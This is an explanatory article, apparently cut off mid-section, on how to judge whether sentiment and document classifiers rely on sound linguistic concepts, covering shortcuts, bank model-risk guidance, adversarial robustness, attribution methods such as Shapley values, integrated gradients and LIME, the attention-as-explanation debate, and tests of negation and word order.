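# Inspecting the linguistic concepts that sentiment and document classifiers rely on

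## Language classifiers and what it means for one to be conceptually sound

A language classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. Companies use classifiers to sort product reviews into positive and negative, route complaints to the right department and tell invoices from contracts. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples without being told which words should count. A network can therefore label film reviews accurately while relying on an actor's name that appears mostly in favourable ones. Such a name is called a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. People usually want the network to use linguistic concepts instead, which are properties of a text that a person can name, such as negation or praise of the acting.

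### From a review to a pair of scores

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) illustrates the problem with a one-sentence review whose writer was excited to watch a film with Morgan Freeman in it but "dozed off immediately". A human reader can easily see that the film was dull, but a classifier that has learned to associate Freeman's name with positive reviews may label this one positive.

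The review first goes through a tokenizer, which splits it into tokens: words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is how the vector at "off" comes to reflect that "dozed" stood just before it. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, Eshuijs and colleagues write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

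$$x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + m^l$$

where $x^l$ is the vector entering the layer, $a^l$ is the contribution of attention and $m^l$ that of the perceptron. Vectors that the layers compute in this way are the model's activations. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one of them and work out how far it pushed the result towards either label.

After the last layer, the network converts a final vector into one raw score, or logit, per label. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. The probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the positive logit minus the negative one. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of −1 gives 27%.

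Classifiers differ in how they produce those last scores and in what they take as input. BERT, released by Google in 2018, is the usual example of a small fine-tuned model. Google trained it on a large body of general text. A developer then adds a scoring layer with one output per label and continues the training on labelled reviews. A large language model does not need this layer. The user puts the review and the label options into a prompt, and the model's next word is the answer. Eshuijs and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a prompt offering "A: negative B: positive" and also training it on labelled reviews. Models for scanned documents also use each word's position on the page, and often an image of the page, so layout can affect the label as much as wording does.

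These differences affect how researchers look for shortcuts. With a fine-tuned BERT, they can search the labelled training set for a suspicious name. But a large language model may have learned its association with Freeman from anywhere in its general training text, which outsiders usually cannot see.

### A term from bank supervision

"Conceptual soundness" was a banking term before researchers applied it to neural networks. In April 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), set out how banks should check the models behind their lending and trading. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually cited by its letter number, SR 11-7, lists evaluation of conceptual soundness as a core element of validation, alongside ongoing monitoring and the comparison of outputs with real outcomes. To evaluate soundness, reviewers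 were to judge a model's design by examining the evidence for the developers' chosen methods and variables and analysing how those choices affect the output.

A reviewer can check a credit model with twenty named inputs by asking why each one is there. This works badly for a review classifier, whose input can be any word in the language and whose internal variables nobody selected. On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes evaluating a model's theoretical construction as suitable for only some models. For the rest, it lists "interpretability measures" and benchmarking against other models as assessments that may be more practical.

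A bank that departs from SR 26-2 faces no supervisory criticism for that alone. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a fine-tuned BERT that scores complaints at a large bank would seem to fall within its scope, while a chatbot prompted to do the same job would not. The OCC (2026) followed later that year with a framework for bank examiners that mainly concerns generative and agentic systems.

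In machine learning the term has a narrower meaning. *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) defines conceptual soundness as the extent to which a model uses features that are appropriate for its task. This is a property of the trained network and has to be measured, whereas bank reviewers had been assessing a model's design and paperwork. The paper accompanied a demonstration at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2021. TruLens is a software library for explaining the behaviour of deep networks, and some of its developers worked at Truera, a company that sells explainability tools.

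In the slides for the demonstration, Datta and colleagues compared two image classifiers on a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat. Both labelled the dog correctly, but one also labelled the cat a dog. Nobody could have told the two models apart from their answers on the dog picture alone. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) explains in a later version of the example that the faulty model had associated a tennis ball with dogs. Freeman's name in the film review is comparable to the tennis ball.

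*Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) extends the idea of conceptual soundness to text and equates it with learning the correct linguistic concepts. By that standard, a model that detects which words occur but ignores their order when order affects meaning is unsound, even if it scores well.

### Whether soundness requires robustness

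Datta and colleagues make a further claim, which is more contentious: a model cannot be conceptually sound unless it is robust to small adversarial changes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. Mangal and colleagues give the standard definition of the robustness at issue. A classifier $F$ is $\epsilon$-locally robust at an input $x$ if

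$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \implies F(x') = F(x)$$

for every input $x'$. No change smaller than $\epsilon$, in whichever measure of distance $p$ stands for, may alter the label. The case for the claim is easy to state for pictures. If noise that no person can see turns a panda into a gibbon, then the thing that changed was not an appropriate feature of pandas, and the model was using it.

This is harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. A researcher can shift the embedding vectors by that much, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any sentence. The nearest equivalent is swapping words for synonyms, and Mangal and colleagues cite attacks that reverse a sentiment prediction this way. Yet replacing "dozed off" with "perked up" is also a small edit, and it should change the label. Someone has to decide which edits preserve the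 meaning, and Mangal and colleagues hold that semantic similarity cannot be formalised. They take this as a reason to stay with numerical distances, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that those distances have much to do with soundness in language.

Choosing a distance is difficult for pictures too. It is fair to ask at what radius robustness is necessary, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the norm and the radius as part of what "robust" means, and finds that neither of the norms it discusses models human perception perfectly. It also explains why small changes do so much damage. If $g$ is the gradient of the score gap, and an attacker may move each input number by at most $\epsilon$, then to a first approximation the gap moves by up to $\epsilon(|g_1| + \dots + |g_n|)$. A review of 15 tokens with 768 numbers each has 11,520 numbers. If the gap has a slope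 of 0.01 in every one of them, shifting each by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the gap by about 1.15, enough to overturn many predictions. A network with this vulnerability could still get nearly all of its score from the right words on reviews that nobody has tampered with.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples on certain classes of problems. If soundness strictly required robustness, no classifier for those problems could be sound. Mangal and colleagues argue, however, that nothing in theory prevents a model from being both accurate and robust when differently labelled inputs lie far enough apart, which they consider a mild assumption.

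A weaker version of the claim seems right, that a classifier shows evidence of unsoundness when a change everyone agrees is irrelevant reverses its label. The 2011 bank guidance makes a similarly limited claim, warning that unexpectedly large changes in output after small changes in input "can indicate an unstable model". Robustness would not be enough to make a classifier sound, because one that labels reviews by actor can keep the same label after every small change and still misrepresent what a review is.

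### Correlated, encoded, relied upon

Three different claims about Freeman's name are easy to confuse.

One claim is that the name "Freeman" correlates with the label. For example, 90% of the training reviews that mention Freeman might be positive. Anyone can establish this by counting reviews, but the count doesn't show what a given network learned. Other words in the same reviews may have predicted the label well enough that training never gave the name any weight.

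Another is that the model's activations encode the name. To test this, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the review mentions Freeman. The probe is almost certain to succeed in the early layers, because the name was part of the input and its token vectors are still there. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, warn that a network need not use the information that a probe finds in it. They cite a study of machine translation in which a classifier could recover tense from the network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, while the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. The network presumably used tense to some degree, but someone who saw only the 90% figure would overestimate how much of that information reached the output.

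Soundness depends on whether the model relies on the name, meaning that its output changes when only the name changes. We can test this by replacing "Morgan Freeman" with a name that the model has no associations with and running the review again. If the gap between the logits falls from 1 to −1, the probability of "positive" drops from 73% to 27%, and the name caused the difference. Eshuijs and colleagues tested for this kind of reliance with actor names that they had planted in the training reviews.

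A classifier can rely on a name even if that name appears equally often in positive and negative labelled reviews. The network may have learned a favourable association with the name during general training and kept it through fine-tuning.

### Why a good test score does not settle it

Developers normally test a classifier on examples held back from training. Suppose they have 100,000 reviews, 1,000 of which mention Freeman, and 900 of those 1,000 are positive. If they set aside a random tenth of all the reviews for testing, about 100 of the 10,000 test reviews will mention Freeman, and about 90 of those will be positive. A classifier that calls every Freeman review positive will get about 90 right, and so will one that goes by the reviewer's opinion but is wrong one time in ten. The two get the same score because the random split preserves the regularity in the test set. Even if the regularity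 broke down completely there, Freeman reviews make up only 1% of the test set, so getting them all wrong would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

A classifier that labels by actor can still be valid by a common definition. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) calls a model valid if it keeps performing well on new, independent data from the population of interest, and this classifier will do so as long as actors and labels stay related in the same way in that population. Drawing a conclusion about the task from a score requires further assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists some of them: the learning problem has to describe the task, the data have to represent the task's classes, and the error measure has to reflect performance on the task. The bank regulators wrote in 2011 that performance on held-out data is no substitute for back-testing, which compares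 a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that its developers did not use. Even back-testing would reveal the Freeman shortcut only if Freeman's films had got worse in the meantime.

### Who decides what is appropriate

Whether the actor's name is an inappropriate feature depends on the task. If the task is to report the opinion a review expresses, the name should not matter, but if it is to guess how many stars the reviewer gave, the name may carry information and using it is reasonable. Under SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, development begins with a clear statement of purpose, which should settle questions like this.

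Developers make that choice first, but both versions of the regulators' guidance call for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults and the standing to get them fixed. The 2011 version adds that validators should generally have no stake in the outcome. Mangal and colleagues appeal instead to what humans recognise as appropriate. That standard works for tennis balls but is less clear for language. Lu and Datta, who want models to respect word order, concede that "film the good very is" can justifiably count as positive, since most people would label it that way.

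### Faithful explanations

Whoever judges whether a classifier is conceptually sound needs to know which features it uses, and depends on an explanation method to find out. The method's faithfulness is how accurately its output reflects what the model computes, whether or not that output looks sensible to people. If a method marks "Morgan Freeman" as the most influential part of the review, either the network relies on the name or the method is mistaken, and the highlighted text looks the same in both cases. The same uncertainty applies when a method marks "dozed off", though fewer people will think to question it. *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness* (2021), a tutorial that Datta and several co-developers of TruLens gave at the KDD data-mining conference, uses faithfulness to distinguish a bad explanation from a bad model.

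Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no separate record of what a real network computes. Lu and Datta therefore began with artificial data. They trained networks on sequences of symbols labelled by a known rule, such as whether the sequence opens with a repeated symbol. If a network got at least 98% of its test sequences right, they took the rule as the correct explanation. They thus inferred the network's inner workings from its accuracy. The same inference fails for film reviews, but it is easier to defend when the experimenters generate the data and can keep shortcuts out.

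## Scoring how much each word contributes to a prediction

A feature attribution method takes a trained classifier and one text, and gives each word a number for its contribution to the classifier's score. Software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap, colouring each word by the sign and size of its number.

The user first has to choose which score to explain, such as a logit or a probability. A word that adds 1 to the gap between the positive and negative logits raises the probability of "positive" by 23 percentage points if the gap was 0, but by less than half a point if it was already 5. The same word can therefore look decisive in a heatmap of logits and negligible in a heatmap of probabilities. If a word is split into several tokens, the user also has to combine their scores. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which explains a classifier of unsafe prompts,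 adds them up.

### Two words and four scores

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores an empty text at 0, "good" alone at +0.8, "not" alone at −0.3 and "not good" at −0.6. An attribution method has to calculate how much each word contributed to the −0.6.

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out or erasure, deletes one word and runs the classifier again. The score of word $i$ is

$$o_i = F(x) - F(x_{-i})$$

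where $F(x)$ is the classifier's score for the whole text and $F(x_{-i})$ its score without that word. For "good" this gives −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3, and for "not" it gives −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4. By this method "good" is a negative word. The two numbers add up to −1.7, nearly three times the score they are supposed to explain.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players. Start from the empty text, add the words one at a time in every possible order, and average the change that each word makes when it arrives. (The order of adding has nothing to do with word order. Once both words are in, the text always reads "not good".)

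| Order of adding | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.8 − 0 = +0.8 | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 |
| "not", then "good" | −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3 | −0.3 − 0 = −0.3 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.85 |

These add up to −0.6, as they should. For a text with a set $N$ of $n$ words, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

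The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other words, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

The methods give "good" different signs because it interacts with "not". The two words' separate scores add up to +0.5, but together they score −0.6, so the interaction contributes −1.1. Occlusion adds the whole −1.1 to each word's score, which takes "good" from +0.8 to −0.3. Shapley values add half to each, which leaves "good" at +0.25. Both numbers are correct. The −0.3 is the effect of "good" when "not" is already there, and the +0.25 is its average effect with and without "not". Someone who wants to know how leaving "good" out of this text would affect the prediction needs the −0.3.

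Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced Shapley values for model predictions under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the numbers plus the score for the empty input must equal the model's score, a condition occlusion fails here. Second, an absent feature must get 0. Third, a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows whichever other features are present.

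These Shapley values don't show whether the classifier has learned how "not" changes the meaning of "good". A classifier that just added +0.25 for every "good" and −0.85 for every "not" would get the same values for "not good". Scoring the phrase as one unit would at least give it a single score of −0.6. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) scores every phrase in a sentence's parse tree, but this requires building the scoring into the classifier and training the two together.

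### Using gradients instead of deletions

Occlusion needs a separate run for each word. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, avoid this by estimating all the deletions from a single run forward and back through the network. The backward run gives the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each number in each word's embedding. A slope for each of several hundred embedding dimensions is not yet a score for a word. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the embedding number it belongs to and adds up the products:

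$$g_i = \nabla_{v_i} F \cdot v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of word $i$. As *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) explains, this is a straight-line estimate of what removing the word would do.

To apply it to "not good", we need scores for words that are only partly present. Let $g$ and $n$ run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), and let the score be $0.8g - 0.3n - 1.1gn$, which reproduces all four values above. When both words are fully present, the slope for "good" is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 and the slope for "not" is −0.3 − 1.1 = −1.4. These slopes match the occlusion results because the score changes linearly with each word when the other is held fixed.

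Real networks bend. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input, to the actual input $x$:

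$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope for "good" at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way is $0.8 - 1.1\alpha$, which averages +0.25. For "not" the average is −0.85. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum, because a computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, usually 20 to 300.

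Integrated gradients matched the Shapley values here, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value, while Shapley values credit half to each input. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' original claims that only integrated gradients satisfy certain conditions, and it provides new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients do satisfy.

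### Fitting a line to thousands of deletions

LIME needs no access to the network's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make thousands of copies of a text, delete a random set of words from each, and run the classifier on all of them. They then fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present:

$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(F(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

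Here $z_i$ is 1 if copy $z$ still has word $i$ and 0 if not, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original text. The weight $\pi$ gives more influence to copies closer to the original. The user sets a maximum number of words for the explanation, and LIME returns the $w_i$ of those words. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest took Ribeiro and colleagues under 3 seconds on a laptop.

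For "not good" there are four possible copies. If the full text has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the best-fitting line gives "good" a score of −0.08 and "not" a score of −1.18. With equal weights, the scores are +0.25 and −0.85, the same as the Shapley values. As the weight of the empty text shrinks towards zero, the scores approach −0.3 and −1.4, the same as occlusion. The sign of the score for "good" therefore depends on the weights, which LIME calculates using $\sigma$, a setting the user chooses.

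Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes this regression return Shapley values for texts of any length. It gives nearly empty copies as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty copies very little. Their earlier paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that switching between these weightings significantly changes how the regression credits non-linear effects.

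| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum | Cost for $n$ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.30 | −1.40 | −1.70 | $n + 1$ runs |
| Gradient times input | −0.30 | −1.40 | −1.70 | one run forward and back |
| Integrated gradients | +0.25 | −0.85 | −0.60 | usually 20 to 300 gradients |
| LIME (weights 1, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.08 | −1.18 | −1.26 | thousands of runs |
| Shapley values | +0.25 | −0.85 | −0.60 | $2^n$ runs, or fewer with sampling |

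Computing exact Shapley values for a 15-word review takes 32,768 runs of the classifier. A film review of 179 tokens, the average length in one widely used dataset, would take more than $10^{53}$ runs, so in practice people estimate the values by sampling.

### From single reviews to a list of words

A developer who wants to know what a classifier relies on overall has to combine scores from many texts. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with occlusion for networks trained on sentences from film reviews. For each word $w$ they averaged over $E_w$, the test texts containing it:

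$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E_w|}\sum_{e \in E_w}\frac{S(e_{-w}) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

where $S$ is the negative log-probability of the correct label, which is large when the model does badly. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but then no score could exceed 1, and its highest is 104.) For their most accurate network the list began with "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). An actor's name near the top of such a list would be a reason to suspect a shortcut.

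A word's average score can hide large differences between texts. In the same network, "best" averaged 4.9, so erasing it usually made predictions worse. But in a sentence advising viewers that the best way to enjoy the film was to lower their expectations, "best" scored −0.80, meaning that the network did better without it. "Pleasing" scored −0.72 in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort". The formula also makes such cases easy to miss in an average, because a score can't fall below −1 but has no upper limit. A few texts on which the network was almost certain can therefore outweigh many in which the word misled it.

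Ribeiro and colleagues rank words by $\sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|}$, where $w_{ij}$ is LIME's score for word $j$ in text $i$. This favours common words. Suppose an actor's name gets +0.9 in 5 of 10,000 reviews and "good" gets +0.1 in 2,000 of them. The name scores √4.5 ≈ 2.1 and "good" scores √200 ≈ 14.1, although the name contributes far more to the prediction whenever it occurs. Averaging each word's scores over the reviews that contain it would rank the name first, but if the scores keep their signs, a name that gets +0.4 in half its reviews and −0.4 in the other half averages zero.

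Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use the list to choose a small set of texts whose explanations together cover the important words, and show people those texts. They discovered from explanations of single texts that a newsgroup classifier relied on header words such as "Posting".

### What stands in for a missing word

Each of these scores compares a word with something else, and the result depends on what that is. The classifier gives "not good" −0.6. Occlusion replaces "good" with a blank and gives it a score of −0.3. If the replacement is "bad" and the classifier gives "not bad" +0.3, "good" gets −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9. If the replacement is "great" and "not great" also scores −0.6, "good" gets 0.

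For text, Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They acknowledge that this doesn't correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models because the path from zero passes through inputs unlike anything in the training data. The scores concentrate on the earliest tokens, whatever the text is about.

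Another option is to fill the gap with real words. Lu and Datta distinguish two ways of drawing them. A conditional fill uses words that are likely given the rest of the text, so the blank in "not ___" would receive words that often follow "not". An interventional fill ignores the rest of the text. Lu and Datta choose the interventional fill because they want to explain the model, and a conditional fill mixes in correlations from the data. As a result, the classifier has to score some very odd sentences.

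Classifiers can behave strangely on odd sentences. Feng and colleagues showed this by repeatedly deleting the least important word for as long as the model kept its answer. They tested models that answer questions and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, not sentiment classifiers. One question asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on. The model gave the same correct answer when the only word left was "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Heatmaps of word importance were also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least after they deleted one word that had been scored as unimportant.

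Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the models had never been trained to be unsure about fragments. After they added that training, the shortest version of a question that still produced the same answer grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states a general rule that an attribution is valid only if the model's training covered the kind of altered inputs that define it. Few existing classifiers meet that condition. Retraining one to meet it produces a different model, which does little to help someone audit the one already in use.

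### Attention weights as explanations

Many sentiment models of the 2010s had an attention layer that gave each word a weight. The weights added up to 1, and the model classified the weighted average of the words' vectors. Researchers often presented these weights as an explanation of the model's predictions.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. They tested mainly bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. Attention agreed poorly with other scores of word importance. On film reviews, its rank correlation with gradient scores averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, and its correlation with occlusion was about 0.30. They also changed the attention weights of trained models directly. In one negative review, the original attention fell on "waste", but they found weights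 that put it on "was" instead and left the model's output at 0.01. They reasoned that if "waste" and "was" explain the output equally well, neither heatmap shows what was responsible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiment with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for every review, with about 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to preserve. Finding such weights does not show that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention provides an explanation, though not the only possible one.

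They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, this caused no loss in F1, a measure of accuracy, though they could not shift the attention as far as in the review-by-review search. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. Its F1 was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from one of the imitating models. The original model had evidently given more weight to words that are informative about sentiment.

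Attention weights don't establish which words a classifier relies on. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that replacing attention with equal weights lowered F1 on film reviews only from 0.902 to 0.879. Attention weights also have no sign, so they can't show that "not" lowered the score and "good" raised it. And the network may already have mixed information about "not" into the vector at "good" before the attention layer receives it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that attention "noisily predicts" importance, and that rankings that use gradients often do better.

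### Large language models as classifiers

When the classifier is a large language model, the score to explain is usually the log-probability of its answer, such as the word "negative". If the model is available only through an API, users can't compute gradients and must use methods such as occlusion, LIME or sampled Shapley values.

The amount of computation Shapley values require is a bigger obstacle with models this size. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies them to language models processing financial text, lists it as a notable limitation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) describes one way to reduce it, which is to divide a fixed prompt into a few segments and score those instead of tokens, so that five segments need only 32 runs.

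Random answers cause a separate problem because the guarantees of Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP*. Suppose "not" alone scores −0.3 on one call and −0.1 on the next. If we use −0.3 to calculate the change from adding "good" and −0.1 to calculate the change from adding "not", the two Shapley values add up to −0.5 instead of −0.6. Storing each answer and reusing it restores the sum, but a new set of calls may still give different values.

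Recent comparisons differ on which method to prefer. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) favours integrated gradients for sentiment because they highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, often highlighted punctuation and the marker at the start of the text. These results are evidence of which heatmaps look sensible to people, but they don't show which heatmaps accurately reflect how the model made its prediction.

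In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried to measure faithfulness on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, remove the rest, and check how much of the model's score remains. In their illustration, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size to see how often the method's choice preserves more of the signal than a random one.

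The result depends heavily on how the other tokens are removed. For Llama 3.2 judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat random choices 86% of the time when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but only 43% of the time when they replaced them with tokens from other texts. On long film reviews, the difference was reversed for most models. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random. About half of those were within five points of 50%, so they are better described as no better than random, but some were much worse, mostly where gradients gave high scores to function words at the start of the sentence. Attention did better than gradients on short sentiment texts, which suggests that the 2019 debate about attention is not settled. In a test on three models, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between faithfulness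 and agreement with the words that human annotators had marked.

Other tests treat each word's score as the probability of keeping that word, then measure how much the output changes. This can be unfair because a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, as Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 keep 2.4 of three words on average, while scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 keep 0.9, even though both sets rank the words in the same order. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. After rescaling, no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output of Llama and Mistral models.

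Deletion tests can also give high scores to heatmaps that highlight only a few words. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients did well on a set of hateful posts by highlighting a few toxic words, while missing the context that the meaning depended on. *DMDIntel*, Huang and Chan's paper and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) each introduce a new attribution method and report strong results for it on tests chosen by the paper's own researchers. Such rankings are weak grounds for choosing a method, given how much Basu and Chakraborty's results changed when they changed only how they removed tokens. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both versions of the test and trusting a heatmap more when the two agree, as they did for Qwen on the sentence-pair task, at 77% each.

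## Testing whether a classifier has learned word order and negation

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) divides understanding negation into recognising the cue (the negating word) and working out its scope (the part of the sentence it applies to). In "the plot is not good but the acting is great", the scope of "not" includes "good" and excludes "great". English marks scope largely through word order, since "not" normally comes before what it negates.

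A classifier can pass simple tests of negation without having learned how negation works. The Learning Interpretability Tool is software that lets developers browse a model's predictions. Its tutorial *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier* examines 67 film-review sentences containing "not", of which a BERT classifier labels 91% correctly. Deleting "not" from "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" produces a strongly positive prediction, and the tutorial concludes that the model handles negation correctly. But a classifier that treated "not" as one more negative word, like "dull", would respond to that deletion in the same way. It would go wrong mainly on phrases such as "not bad".

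Scores for single words also can't show whether a classifier has learned word order. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values remove words from "not good" but never test the classifier on "good not". Suppose two classifiers both give the scores used earlier: +0.8 for "good", −0.3 for "not" and −0.6 for "not good". One ignores word order and so also gives "good not" −0.6, while the other gives it +0.5, the sum of the two separate scores, because it has learned that "not" doesn't affect a word before it. All three methods return the same word scores for both classifiers.

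### How much the pair adds

A pairwise interaction is what two words contribute together beyond what they contribute separately:

$$I_{ij} = F(\{i,j\}) - F(\{i\}) - F(\{j\}) + F(\varnothing)$$

For "not good" this is −0.6 − 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = −1.1, as found earlier. A classifier that only added up word scores would have an interaction of 0, so this one does more than add. In a longer text, the interaction can change with the other words present, and averaging over every combination of them is slow. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee estimated in *Explaining Explanations* (2020) that even a sampled average would take about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

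Contextual decomposition avoids deleting words and follows a phrase through the network instead. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed it for LSTMs, which read a text word by word and update a memory by multiplying vectors together. The method splits each vector into a part $\beta$ that comes from the chosen phrase alone and a part $\gamma$ for everything else. Leaving out bias terms, a multiplication then expands into four products:

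$$(\beta_1+\gamma_1)(\beta_2+\gamma_2) = \beta_1\beta_2 + \beta_1\gamma_2 + \gamma_1\beta_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2$$

The phrase gets $\beta_1\beta_2$, and the rest of the text gets the other three products. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to a sum, the method splits the result among the terms by averaging each term's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, as Shapley values do. After the last word, the $\beta$ part of the final vector gives the phrase's score. To measure negation, Murdoch and colleagues score the whole phrase and subtract the scores of the negating word and the words it negates.

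One test of contextual decomposition used an LSTM that labelled 87.2% of film-review sentences correctly. The interaction scores for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting". When the same calculation used occlusion, the scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

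Murdoch and colleagues count that last result against the other methods. This seems hasty, because a negative score for a positive word can be correct, as occlusion's −0.3 for "good" was. Their tests also compare scores with human labels for phrases, so they show that the scores look sensible, not that the LSTM computes sentiment this way. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that the decomposition is only approximate, partly because of how it divides credit between a phrase and the phrase's interactions with other words. The original method could not handle a transformer's attention layers, but *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) supplies rules for them.

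Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced, work on any network with usable second derivatives. The integrated-gradients score for "good" changes when "not" changes, so they apply integrated gradients again, this time to that score:

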